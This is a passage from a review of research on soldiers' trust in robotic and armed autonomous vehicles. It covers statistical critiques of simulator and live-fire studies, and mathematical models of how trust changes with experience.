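An experiment by Gutzwiller and Reeder, which Yurkovich and colleagues used as a model, did let people see the results of training. Participants helped train software that planned searches in a virtual environment, then compared plans developed with human help with plans the software had developed alone. They chose the human-guided plans more often but reported trusting them less. However, other participants had shaped the human-guided plans they judged, so the result is weak evidence about people's trust in a machine they have trained themselves.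 Yurkovich and colleagues cite a later paper by the same pair as evidence that people may trust such software more, but that work also used a virtual environment.

### An effect that is too large

Yurkovich and colleagues found only one significant difference between the groups, which was the time spent in the game. They report an effect size of *d* = 3.017, meaning that the groups' averages differed by about three standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals vary. By the usual rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is large, and a value of 3 would mean that the two groups hardly overlapped.

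The number comes from a mix-up. The paper gives the standard deviations as 94.7 and 70.6 seconds, and dividing the 252-second difference by their combined value does give 3.017. But 94.7 and 70.6 behave like standard errors, which describe how uncertain an average is and are much smaller than standard deviations. A *t* value is the difference divided by its standard error, so if they are standard errors:

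*t* = 252 / √(94.7² + 70.6²) ≈ 2.1

The paper prints 2.05. If they really were standard deviations, *t* would be above 6, even with only ten Marines in each group.

A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. The degrees of freedom, 15.55, suggest that the comparison covered only about 20 of the 40 Marines. The true standard deviations would then be roughly 300 and 220 seconds, and *d* would be about 1. If the comparison covered all 40, *d* would be about 0.7. Either effect is sizable, but the evidence for it is weak because the reported p of .029 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about .058.

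The paper also mislabels the standard errors of the trust scores as standard deviations. If the printed values, 0.181 and 0.172, were standard deviations, nearly all the Marines in a group would have given almost the same rating. Treating them as standard errors gives *t* = 0.68, close to the printed 0.669, and standard deviations of about 0.79. The printed effect size (*d* = 0.211) is correct here, so the mistake does not exaggerate the difference in trust.

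Another effect size seems to be a copying error. For the gap in trust between Marines who chose autonomy and those who chose remote control, the paper reports *d* = 0.373, the same value it gives for a difference in counting times. The reported *t* value implies a *d* of about 0.47, so the gap is a little larger than it looks, though still not significant.

The thesis behind the paper also describes a scoring error. Yurkovich and colleagues reversed the answers to the five unfavourable statements on the 12-statement Jian scale by subtracting them from 7 instead of 8, which took one point off each and lowered everyone's average by 0.42. The corrected averages would be 5.21 for the Marines who "trained" the robot and 5.38 for the others. The gap stays the same, but anyone using the uncorrected averages to compare these Marines with people in another experiment would underestimate the Marines'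 trust.

Even if the difference in playing time is real, it may have nothing to do with trust. Yurkovich and colleagues think it may show a preference for robots that users train themselves. Marines may have taken more care because they thought the robot was copying them. They may also have done so because a man introduced as the game's creator sat in the room watching them, apparently only in the group that "trained" the robot, and people tend to take more care when someone is watching.

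### What counts as experience

"Experience" can mean at least four things in these studies: years of military service, a lot of video gaming, work with other robots, or work with this particular robot. Each may affect trust differently. Soldiers learn during their service what a mission demands and how equipment fails. Gaming may make the controls easier for them and so raise their self-confidence. Working with other robots gives them a general idea of how often such machines fail, but they learn this robot's record only by working with it.

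Ortiz and colleagues measured soldiers' length of service and asked about their weapons experience. They report nothing about earlier experience with robots, although their explanation of the results depends on such experience. The soldiers' experience with the remote weapon was limited to one practice scenario for the gunners and two missions for the team. The Australian survey recorded each cadet's service and year of study, but it asked about imaginary robots, which no cadet could have used. In the convoy simulation, drivers used the automation for up to about 48 minutes, and Neubauer and colleagues don't report the drivers' military service or experience with robots.

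The participants at Camp Lejeune were all infantrymen ranked from lance corporal to sergeant, so their length of service probably varied less than it does across an army. Yurkovich and colleagues recorded how long each man played their game, but do not report how much he played other games or whether he had used a real robot before. They assumed that few of the men had much experience working in teams with robots.

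None of the four studies reports gaming experience. Most participants in the 2007 reconnaissance experiment had several years of it, but Freedy and colleagues did not compare them with people who had none. In that experiment, people who began with the worst vehicle later drove the better ones by hand more than other participants did, which suggests why time with other robots matters.

Because these kinds of experience often go together, comparing novices with veterans can't show which one matters. A veteran is older, has seen more equipment break, is more likely to have used a robot, and may have grown up with different games. A better study would compare soldiers with the same length of service who had and had not worked with robots, and would also ask about gaming. The researchers could then have half of each group practise with a simulated robot that acts by itself and sometimes fails,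 and measure everyone's trust before the practice, after it, and after a run with the real robot. If the real robot failed in the same conditions as the simulated one, they could also check whether the soldiers who had practised stepped in at the right moments.

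## Crews and platoons in simulators, exercises and live fire

A soldier who scouts with a small robot can decide for himself how much to trust it, but an armed robotic vehicle usually has a crew, and the person who fires its weapon may never drive it. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes one such crew. Five people riding in one Humvee control a second, armed Humvee with nobody aboard. One drives their own vehicle, one searches for targets and measures their range with a laser, one drives the robot, one aims and fires its weapon, and a commander authorises each shot.

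The gunner in this crew could trust the weapon's automatic tracking but doubt the man driving the robot. He could also trust both and still doubt that five people can find, identify and hit a target in 50 seconds. A single trust rating would mix these opinions. In the *Minecraft* experiment with 22 teams, trust in a vehicle fell after a breakdown, while trust in the team held steady. Opinions can also spread within a crew. A gunner who hears the driver complain about the robot may think less of it without having driven it.

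### Two cadets and a retired master gunner

In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) ran the real Wingman software in a simulator at West Point. In each crew, one cadet drove the robot and another fired its weapon. A retired Army master gunner from the research team played the commander, and the researchers simulated the other two roles. The final data cover 24 cadets in 12 crews, although the report's summary gives 28.

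The robot could follow a planned route by itself, and its weapon system could help find targets and stay aimed at them. After five minutes of training and an untimed practice run, each crew completed two exercises of five engagements. An engagement is an encounter with one set of targets. It is worth up to 100 points, and a crew needs at least 70 to qualify. Targets stayed up for 100 seconds in the first exercise and for the Army's standard 50 seconds in the second.

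Crews averaged 61 points per engagement in the first exercise and 65 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cadets' confidence in their team's ability to operate the robot rose by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale between the practice run and the first exercise, and by another 0.5 by the second. Trust in the weapon's autonomy averaged 4.4 among gunners and 4.6 among drivers, while their other ratings of readiness, confidence and trust averaged between 5.3 and 5.8.

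Schaefer and colleagues read the positive correlations among these ratings as a sign that the crews were cohesive. But the correlations relate each cadet's ratings to his own other ratings, not to his partner's, so they cannot show whether the two agreed. They do show that trust in people and trust in a machine can be only weakly related. Among drivers, confidence in the team correlated at *r* = .86 with self-confidence but at *r* = .20 with trust in the weapon's autonomy. Among gunners, who used the weapon, confidence in the team correlated at *r* = .57 with trust in its autonomy.

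Crews that hit targets faster in the second exercise also reported more trust in the weapon's autonomy (*r* = −.63). The report calls this correlation significant but gives p = .060. With 12 crews, an *r* of that size would give a p of about .03, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong. If the correlation is real, good shooting may have raised trust in the weapon, or cadets who trusted its automatic aiming may have used it more and so fired sooner.

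The average time from noticing a target to hitting it fell from about 37 seconds in the first exercise to about 26 in the second. Practice probably helped, but targets were also exposed for less time in the second exercise, which ruled out slow hits. A crew that needed 80 seconds would have raised the average in the first exercise but scored no hit in the second.

The researchers also filmed the cadets' faces and had them wear wrist sensors. Comparing the two roles gives a rough idea of which measures agreed.

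| Measure | Gunners compared with drivers |
|---|---|
| Rated workload | Higher |
| Rated distress | Higher |
| "Happiness" and "contempt" in the face | Higher |
| Heart rate | Lower |
| Skin conductance, a sign of arousal | Lower in training, similar in the exercises |
| Rated readiness, confidence and trust in the autonomy | No reliable difference |

The gunners reported having a harder job than the drivers, but the drivers had higher heart rates. Neither result is much evidence about trust, which the two groups rated about equally.

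Schaefer and colleagues expected a trusting operator to be calm, with a low heart rate, low skin conductance and high heart-rate variability (the variation in time between beats). In the exercises, all three rose above their resting levels. The increases in heart rate and skin conductance suggest low trust, but the increase in variability suggests high trust. The report attributes the greater variability to cadets getting to know each other, but elsewhere it says variability fell.

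The facial results are also hard to interpret. Drivers whose faces showed more "disgust" reported a more positive mood (*r* = .61), which the researchers suggest may reflect frustration with a monotonous job. The correlation may just be chance, because they compared seven expressions with seven mood scores for two roles in two exercises, which makes 196 correlations. About ten of these would reach the 5% level by chance alone, and the report lists seven.

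They also trained software to detect from the wrist-sensor data whether a cadet was engaging a target. The best version was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used only the movement of the gunner's wrist along one axis, and none of the heart or skin signals. The sensor is a long way from measuring whether a gunner trusts his vehicle, since it can barely be used to detect whether he is shooting.

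### Seven soldiers and 300 measurements

Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, studied fewer but far more experienced participants. Six National Guard soldiers and one from the Army Evaluation Center, with 12 to 39 years of service, operated a simulated control vehicle and two robotic combat vehicles. Six took part in the first week and all seven in the second. They completed 17 scenarios of about an hour each, with missions such as attacks and hasty defences.

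The soldiers always had a shared map and software that helped them recognise targets. In some missions, they could also use voice commands, a menu of ready-made formations, and a display that showed the commander fuel, ammunition and casualty figures. After missions, they rated the automation on two questionnaires, one of them the Jian scale, and their human teammates on a third. The researchers recorded heartbeat, breathing, brain activity, eye movements and speech, and compared about 300 variables with the ratings.

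On the Jian scale, trust and distrust were almost uncorrelated. Favourable statements correlated with each other (.52 on average), as did unfavourable ones (.32), but the average correlation between the two kinds was −.02. Wright and colleagues had also found two factors in the scale, though theirs were related. Both results support reporting separate scores for trust and distrust.

Trust in people and trust in machines also went with different bodily states.

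| Correlation with | Trust in teammates | Trustworthiness of the system | Trust in automation (Jian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | .04 | .37 | −.02 |
| Heart-rate variability | .22 | −.30 | −.23 |
| Breathing rate | −.21 | .31 | .53 |

Soldiers showed signs of being calmer when they trusted their teammates more. When they trusted the automation more, they breathed faster and their heart-rate variability tended to be lower. The correlations of −.21 and −.23 narrowly miss significance. The report's text also describes heart rate as falling with trust in teammates and rising with trust on the Jian scale, but both correlations are practically zero. The report gives exactly the same figures for a second measure of team trust, about cooperation, as for the first, presumably because of a copying error.

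Soldiers may have valued the automation most on hard missions, when they were already under strain. The pattern may also come from differences between individuals. The p-values imply about 70 to 80 sets of answers from seven people, and the analysis treats them as independent. A single soldier who breathed fast and liked the automation throughout could have produced much of the correlation.

In a stricter analysis that corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 287 heart, brain and eye measurements correlated with trust in teammates, but some correlated with answers to six of the 18 statements about the automation. For example, agreement with "I can trust the system" correlated with greater variation in pupil size (*r* = .60). Crowell and colleagues note that such variation has accompanied fatigue and boredom in other studies, and suggest that automation had left the soldiers with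 less to do. If so, a soldier who rightly trusts the system and one who has stopped paying attention to it might produce the same signal.

Soldiers' speech also offered possible indicators of trust. Their trust in teammates correlated with how much they said, how positive and friendly their language was, and how closely they matched each other's speaking style. Their trust in automation correlated with how descriptive their speech was.

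The two simulator studies agree most clearly on heart-rate variability, which rose as the cadets worked together and was higher when the soldiers trusted their teammates. This is weak support for using it to measure trust, because the cadets' heart rates rose too. Neither study deliberately varied the automation's reliability, so neither could test whether any signal tracks well-placed trust. Crowell and colleagues plan to vary trust deliberately in later experiments.

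### A toolkit for team trust

Army researchers have begun to combine such measures in one piece of software. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) builds on a plan with five kinds of evidence: self-reports, communication, physiological responses, eye movements and use of the controls, and facial expressions. The first version of the toolkit covers only self-reports and communication.

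Researchers can choose from about 40 questionnaires to collect self-reports of trust. Some measure how readily a person trusts people or technology in general, and others measure how much the person trusts a particular system now. Using both kinds would help distinguish a soldier who distrusts this vehicle from one who distrusts most machines.

The software shows who spoke, when, and on which radio network. It can also draw the crew as a network and sort their words into categories. In one example with simulated data, a single crew member accounts for 92% of the messages on the command network over 23 seconds. That person could be a commander doing his job, or one whose crew has stopped answering him. The transcripts may also be unreliable, since speech recognition performed poorly in the laboratory's earlier experiments.

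The display is meant for vehicle commanders as well as researchers, so it has to be easy to read. It shows high trust in green, medium trust in yellow and orange, and low trust in red. This colour scheme is wrong for calibration because it would show green for a crew that completely trusted a failing vehicle and red for one that had rightly lost faith in it. Neubauer and colleagues recognise the problem and say that a planned module, which would advise when to intervene, may need to use green for calibrated trust and red for trust that is too high or too low. The software would then need a record of how well the vehicle was performing, which questionnaires and radio logs don't contain.

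### Live ammunition at Fort Benning

In October 2018, a Marine crew and an Army crew became the first troops to operate the real Wingman vehicles. They trained in a classroom, in the simulator and on the range at Fort Benning, Georgia, then ran through seven engagements several times, without ammunition, with blanks and with live rounds. An engineer drove the control vehicle. During live fire, the robot stood still with its wheels chocked because a safety rule forbade shooting on the move.

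The table gives total scores out of 700, with the number of qualifying engagements in brackets.

| Run | Army crew | Marine crew | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, 23 October | 306 (3) | 178 (2) | 556 (5) |
| Blanks, 24 October | 655 (7) | 543 (5) | – |
| No ammunition, 25 October | 677 (7) | 579 (6) | – |
| Live, 25 October | 563 (4) | 327 (2) | – |

(Five of the Army crew's scores in its last live run reached 70. The report counts four as qualifying, perhaps because a crew also has to reach 70 on each separate target.)

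On the same day, both crews scored much lower with live rounds than in dry runs without ammunition. An observer who saw only the dry runs would have thought the Army crew and its robot were almost perfect. But the dry runs left no bullet holes to count, so the commander judged when a target had been hit. Those scores reflect how well the crew followed the procedure, not whether the weapon would have hit anything.

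Schaefer and colleagues report that the robot lost its link to the crew, screens froze, and the weapon misfired several times. Once the weapon fired at too high an angle and the crew had to cease fire. In another live run, it kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. The machine was not at fault when a Marine reversed the robot with the controls at their most sensitive setting and nearly hit the safety vehicle.

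The crews said lost connections damaged their trust and the unreliable weapon made them feel unsafe. The report gives no trust ratings, so it is unclear how far their trust fell or whether it recovered between 23 and 25 October. Still, their complaints closely match the list of faults, which is better evidence of calibration than a high or low rating alone would be.

One fault was partly a misunderstanding. Gunners often saw the weapon jump when they armed it, and it seemed to them to have moved on its own. The engineers had designed it to rise into a "surveillance mode" when the gunner disarmed it and pressed a switch on the grip, but they had not realised that crews would disarm it after every engagement. They removed the movement rather than explain it, which was probably wiser with a loaded weapon.

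### Good scores and low trust at Fort Carson

By March 2020, the Army Research Laboratory had published its closing documentation on the Wingman project. Later that year, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried a different pair of vehicles and rated their trust in them. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) covers 12 soldiers from one platoon. Eight sat in modified armoured vehicles, driving armed robotic vehicles and firing their weapons, and the other four crewed the armoured vehicles. All had practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

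Four robot crews completed seven live-fire engagements each. Two crews qualified on all seven and one on six, while the least experienced crew qualified on three because it was slow to find and hit targets. In total, the crews qualified on 23 of 28 engagements, far better than the Wingman crews did in their live runs. The two events used different vehicles, crews and ranges, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

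The robot crews' opinion of their vehicles was low. They rated them from 1 to 7 on four qualities.

| | Robot drivers | Robot gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Every average is below the midpoint of 4. The drivers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which fits seven answers, and the gunners' averages fit six. That makes 13 answers from eight soldiers, so some must have answered more than once. The published average and standard deviation for the drivers' rating of trustworthiness fit five answers of 1 (the lowest possible), one of 2 and one of 4.

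The crews also rated the vehicles' camera systems from 0 to 100. The robots' drivers gave an average rating of 26, while the averages for the other three roles were between 43 and 52. Ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 32 or more. Brewer and colleagues think faulty displays contributed to this variation.

Gunners rated the robot's autonomy a 2, although they never used its autonomous driving. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have adopted the drivers' opinion. Relying on the driver is sensible if the driver judges the machine well, but two low ratings from one vehicle may then reflect only one person's experience. A researcher who treated them as independent would overestimate the evidence against the vehicle.

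### Under-trust or sound judgement?

The Fort Carson gunnery score measures the crew and the vehicle together, and Brewer and colleagues found that soldiers did many tasks by hand. A crew that drove the robot manually, found the targets itself and fired the weapon could score 700 points even if the autonomy barely worked. So although most crews shot well, their scores don't show that they trusted their robots too little. Participants in the 2007 reconnaissance experiment similarly finished their missions faster with a vehicle that had not improved.

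A low rating for autonomy may be accurate for a vehicle that its driver steers by hand. The soldiers also had a practical reason to steer it themselves. Gunnery rewards speed, and the robot had a speed limit in autonomous mode, so even a driver who believed the autonomy worked perfectly might have switched it off.

Safety is another reason not to judge trust by the score. If a weapon did something dangerous in one engagement in a hundred, a crew would have about a 75% chance (0.99²⁸) of completing 28 engagements without seeing it happen. The crew could therefore get a perfect score on the range with a dangerous weapon. In discussions after the exercises, the soldiers brought up safety and said they were unsure how reliable the systems were. Their doubts seem reasonable for prototypes with known technical faults.

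There is also some evidence of under-trust. The soldiers were slow to use the new technology even after substantial training. If the autonomy did work in some conditions, they would not have found out by driving manually, a problem Lee and See describe for automation that carries out actions. Early disappointment with the displays might also have lowered their trust in functions that worked well.

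On the available evidence, the soldiers' caution looks more like good judgement than under-trust. The published figures cannot settle the question, because they give no failure rate for any function. Brewer and colleagues would have needed to report how often the vehicle left its route while driving autonomously, the cameras failed and the weapon malfunctioned, and to ask the soldiers about each function separately. The caution would become under-trust if engineers fixed the vehicle and the soldiers' trust ratings did not rise.

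Brewer and colleagues also analysed the crews' speech in four of the gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", made up 6% to 8% of most conversations but about 4% in the lowest-scoring run. They suggest that such words may indicate effective teamwork and perhaps trust. But a crew that finds fewer targets may simply have less to say about them. If so, the word count would reflect what the gunnery score already measures rather than trust.

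### Cadets who could leave the robot behind

In a field study at the U.S. Military Academy, researchers brought a four-legged Spot robot to summer training, where cadets practised a raid in an urban area and an attack from dense woods. The cadets could leave the robot out of their plans, whereas the soldiers at Fort Carson had to use theirs because the exercise was about the robot. Spot seemed to obey spoken orders, but a trained researcher walked with the squad and controlled it, another use of the Wizard of Oz method.

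Afterwards, 55 cadets rated their trust in the robot on Schaefer's short scale and described the robot on a second questionnaire. Two-thirds had never worked with a military robot. Cadets who found the robot more likeable trusted it more (*r* = .50), as did those who thought it more intelligent (.36) or safer (.32). Whether it seemed human-like (−.08) or alive (.12) made no detectable difference to trust, so looking like a machine may not make a robot less trusted.

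The same people gave both sets of answers at the same time. A cadet who had enjoyed the exercise might have rated the robot higher on everything, so the correlations don't show that making a robot more likeable would make soldiers trust it more. They also don't show that soldiers should trust a more likeable robot more, because likeability is no guide to whether the robot will find a man behind a door.

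The cadets were free to ignore the robot, which made the setting realistic but the data harder to use. Some platoons planned without it and left it on standby. They may have distrusted it, but a platoon leader with an hour to plan a raid may also prefer what he has already practised. The researchers did not report whether trust was higher among cadets who used the robot more. They also collected questionnaires from the squads that had the robot, so the study provides little evidence about cadets who decided they could do without it.

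### From tabletop to live fire with 114 soldiers

The most varied programme comes from the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which the U.S. Department of Defense established in 2023. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the center's work on armed systems with 114 soldiers at six events. Most of the systems were drones, but they included a four-legged ground robot.

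| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned two missions without robots, then with those expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled and watched four drone systems, and heard why some had failed |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained on new systems and took them into mock battles over three weeks |
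| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used networked sensors, weapons and robots in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or worked with the four-legged robot (6) |

At the force-on-force exercise, 11 members of one platoon rated an armed drone before training, after training, after platoon missions and after company missions. Most field studies lack such a sequence, which could show whether trust changes when soldiers learn about a system or only when they fight with it.

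The researchers also wanted a questionnaire for soldiers with armed robots, because general trust scales omit concerns specific to battle. With advisers from West Point, they wrote questions that compare the robot with a "battle buddy". The questions are about whether it would stay concealed, give proper covering fire, watch the flank, avoid hitting friendly troops, and carry out an order to kill without constant supervision.

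They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. It produced four:

- whether the system works and follows the mission plan
- whether it is negligent or dangerous
- how it compares with a soldier
- a group of favourable statements about trust that had negative weights

The last one puzzled the researchers, who had expected favourable statements to have positive weights. They conclude that this version may not measure trust clearly, and they blame confusing questions, including some that asked two things at once.

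The negative sign may matter less than it seems, because the direction of a factor is arbitrary. If all the statements in the group had negative weights, an analyst could reverse every sign and call the factor "trust" instead of "lack of trust". It is harder to explain why direct statements about trust formed a separate group from statements about whether the system works, is dangerous or matches a soldier. Perhaps soldiers use the word "trust" for something else, such as whether a machine should have a weapon at all. The groups may also be unstable, because they came from 67 soldiers at three events, and some soldiers answered more than once about systems as different as a drone and a mission planner.

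The live-fire event had an unusually strong design. The researchers assigned the 18 drone users to three groups that would experience different levels of success, which could have shown whether trust follows performance on real equipment. But the trial stopped when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned. Only four of its six users adjusted its sights and finished a practice round, and the planned live fire at targets never took place.

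Mezzacappa and colleagues rightly call the broken drones an important data point, since the soldiers filled in questionnaires before and after their experience with the equipment. But the breakdowns probably blurred the difference between the groups, because a soldier assigned to a successful drone who then watched it break had also seen a failure. In 2025, the researchers were still analysing the recordings and questionnaires, and their account includes no trust scores for any of the six events.

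### What a real range adds and what it costs

Soldiers at Fort Benning ran into problems that nobody had thought to include in simulations, where researchers plan the vehicle's failures. They struggled to edit a route on a touchscreen in a moving vehicle, and one commander's screen responded poorly to touch at about 13°C. These problems are small, but at the wrong moment a driver who can't move a waypoint will take over from the robot even if he trusts it.

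A simulator can also lead crews to trust capabilities that the real vehicle does not yet have. The Wingman simulator had a feature that swung the weapon towards a target as soon as the laser operator had marked it. Both crews liked it and asked to use it on the range, where it was switched off because it did not point the weapon accurately enough. Training on a simulated vehicle is good preparation only if the simulated vehicle has the same weaknesses as the real one. Two participants also wanted more varied practice, and according to the report, drilling a single scenario can make crews overconfident.

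Live trials are realistic but offer weak comparisons. There were two crews at Fort Benning and four at Fort Carson, and neither event had a control group, such as a crew that fired from an ordinary manned vehicle on the same course. The equipment also kept changing. Engineers updated the Wingman simulator's software on 1, 17 and 19 October 2018, and the crews began training on it on 22 October, when some of the new parts did not yet work together. Such changes make it hard to tell whether any rise in trust came from what the soldiers learnt or from the engineers' fixes.

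Mezzacappa and colleagues combined the two settings. They spent a month with soldiers before, during and after the force-on-force exercise, with cameras on the operators' uniforms and recorders on their commanders. They then built the human and machine errors they had seen into a virtual environment, using terrain from the tabletop exercise. A later experiment could give every soldier the same lost link at the same point in the mission, and compare soldiers who had experienced one in the field with those who had not.

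## Mathematical models of how experience changes trust

A squad leader who has seen his UGV succeed eight times and fail twice probably trusts it differently than he did at the start. A mathematical model specifies how much each event changes his trust, and researchers can compare its results with people's actual ratings. Lee and Moray developed an early model of this kind with their simulated processing plant. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, their operators rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. The model calculated trust from its previous level, how well the task had gone, and whether the automation had failed.

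### Predict, observe, correct

In *Extending Three Existing Models to Analysis of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) borrows one model from control engineering. In this model, the operator predicts what the robot will do, observes what it does, and corrects the prediction by part of the error.

Suppose the squad leader estimates a 60% chance that his UGV will choose the right doorway, and afterward corrects his estimate by a quarter of any error. If the vehicle chooses correctly, his estimate was 40 points too low, so it rises by 10 points to 70%. If the vehicle chooses wrongly, his estimate was 60 points too high, so it falls by 15 points to 45%.

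Operators must correct their predictions to learn from experience, but if they corrected by the whole error each time, they would always expect the vehicle to repeat its last performance. A Kalman filter, the engineering method behind this account, sets the size of the correction according to uncertainty. The correction is large when operators are unsure of their prediction and small when they can't see the result clearly, for example because dust hides which doorway the vehicle entered.

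*A Kalman estimation model of human trust in supervisory control* turns Sheridan's account into a working model and tests it on existing data from people supervising swarms of robots. The model outperformed two other kinds of model. It combines feedback from results with anticipation, so it could represent a soldier whose trust falls when he sees the vehicle heading for rubble, before anything has gone wrong.

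### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a simpler rule. They describe trust with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust) whose shape depends on two numbers. The first, α, stands for good experiences with the robot, and the second, β, for bad ones. Each success adds a weight to α and each failure adds a weight to β. Expected trust is the average of the curve:

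expected trust = α / (α + β)

The starting values of α and β represent the operator's initial opinion. In the example below, both start at 2. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 2 to β, so this operator weighs failures twice as heavily as successes.

| What the operator has seen | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.500 |
| One success | 3 | 2 | 0.600 |
| One failure | 2 | 4 | 0.333 |
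| 8 successes, 2 failures | 10 | 6 | 0.625 |
| 80 successes, 20 failures | 82 | 42 | 0.661 |
| 800 successes, 200 failures | 802 | 402 | 0.666 |

The vehicle in the bottom three rows is 80% reliable, but trust settles at about 0.667. If *r* is the robot's reliability, the long-run value is

*r* × success weight / (*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight)

which here is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4). The starting values have dropped out, so long experience removes any effect of first opinions but not the effect of the unequal weights. The same operator would settle at 0.82 with a 90% reliable vehicle and at 0.33 with a 50% reliable one. His trust would match the vehicle's reliability only if he weighed successes and failures equally, or if the vehicle always succeeded or always failed. Experience alone therefore does not calibrate someone who weighs failures more heavily.

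This conclusion assumes that 0.8 is the right level of trust for an 80% reliable robot, although trust ratings and reliability have different units. The operator may also judge failures harshly because missing a gunman is so dangerous. But if his low opinion of the vehicle already reflects that danger, he may count it twice when he decides what to do.

In the Beta model, as in Sheridan's account, each event corrects the prediction by part of the error. The first success raises the operator's trust a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1, because its weight of 1 is a fifth of the new total of 5. As the total grows, each event changes his trust less. If a soldier who had worked with many robots started with α and β at 20, a first failure would lower his trust only to 0.476, while the newcomer's trust in the table falls to 0.333. This is one way to represent a difference between novices and experienced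 soldiers, provided that the earlier experience applies to the new machine.

A failure can also move trust further than a success when both have the same weight. If α is 9 and β is 1, expected trust is 0.9. With weights of 1, a success raises it by about 0.01 and a failure lowers it by about 0.08, because trust near the top of the scale has more room to fall than to rise. A sharp drop after one failure is therefore weak evidence that a person weighs failures more heavily than successes. To judge that, researchers need to know how high the person's trust was before the failure.

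The model's prediction also depends on what the operator counts as a success. In the 2007 reconnaissance experiment, trust in the worst vehicle rose even though it almost always missed when it fired unaided. The model would predict this rise if participants counted completed missions, but it would predict low trust if they counted the vehicle's shots.

### How closely the model follows people's ratings

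Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones and checked the drones' images for threats, but could see only one task at a time. The drones' threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants rated their trust after every trial.

For each person, the software estimated starting values and two weights that made that person's ratings likely, giving preference to values that were common among the other 38 people. It used the person's first ten ratings, and then one more after every ten trials, to predict the rest. The typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a more recent model, Optimo. However, Guo and Yang had altered both of those models to use only the drones' record.

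This is a partial test on unseen people, because the software had some ratings from the person it was predicting. The error fell to 0.059 with a rating after every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one after every 25. Guo and Yang compared only the three models with each other. It would be useful to compare them with simply repeating each person's last rating, since most people's trust varied at first and then settled.

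For most participants, failures had a larger estimated weight than successes. On average, they also started with a favourable opinion of the drones.

Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" behaved roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" kept changing their ratings by large amounts, and "disbelievers" gave very low ratings throughout. The sorting used each person's average trust and the model's prediction error, so an oscillator is largely someone whose ratings the model predicts poorly. The poor fit could come from a changeable temperament, careless use of the scale, or attention to something other than whether the alerts were right.

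### The order of events

The simple Beta model counts only total successes and failures, so two failures followed by eight successes produce the same trust as the reverse order. This conflicts with the 2007 experiment, where people who started with the worst vehicle later drove the better ones by hand more. If operators carried one running total from vehicle to vehicle, the early failures would explain that result, but the model would then wrongly predict that people who started with better vehicles would drive the worst one by hand less.

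Such models are commonly changed to include forgetting. Suppose α and β both shrink by 10% before each new event is added, so that older events gradually lose influence. A model can also weight events differently, for example by counting each of the first five twice. The table shows expected trust after the same eight successes and two failures, using the starting values and basic weights from the earlier example.

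| Version of the model | Two failures first | Two failures last |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10% forgetting | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| First five events count double | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Forgetting makes the order of events matter, but it gives the latest events the most influence, so it doesn't explain a lasting first impression. Giving early events more weight does produce a lasting effect, as would letting a bad start permanently increase the weight of later failures. The 2007 experiment can't show which version is right, because its order effect was in manual driving, not in trust ratings.

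Forgetting is more useful when the vehicle's reliability changes. Suppose a UGV has been 80% reliable over 100 tasks on roads and then drops to 40% in rubble. After 20 tasks there, the simple model still gives expected trust of about 0.58, because the long record on roads outweighs the recent failures. With 10% forgetting, it is about 0.29. But with forgetting, trust never fully settles. Even after years with a steady, 80% reliable vehicle, one failure would lower the operator's trust by about 0.10, compared with only about 0.01 after 100 tasks in the simple model.

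Neither version represents an operator who knows that roads and rubble are different. To do so, the model would need separate totals for each kind of ground, which would give the operator's trust what Lee and See call specificity.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (2021) takes a more detailed approach, based on memory. It uses ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thought in which unused memories become harder to recall. The simulated person bases each decision on remembered cases. The model matched people's decisions about whether to obtain and rely on an automated aid while searching a drone's images, and its estimate of the aid's reliability resembled their ratings.

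Operators also learn from each other. *TIP* (2023), short for "trust inference and propagation", extends the Beta model to teams by letting a person's trust in a robot change when a teammate reports how much he trusts it. The gunners at Fort Carson may have formed their opinion of the robot's driving this way. The model assumes that people report their trust truthfully and as a single number. A driver might be less frank with a commander who is keen on the robot, and a gunner who hears about one breakdown from three people might count it as three breakdowns.

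### Estimating trust from the body and from behaviour

The models above require knowing whether the robot succeeded, which may not be clear until long after the event. Other researchers try to estimate trust from signals the operator gives off while working. A robot could then respond to a change in trust without interrupting the operator. *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019), a concept paper without data, proposes that the machine also model how far it can trust the user.

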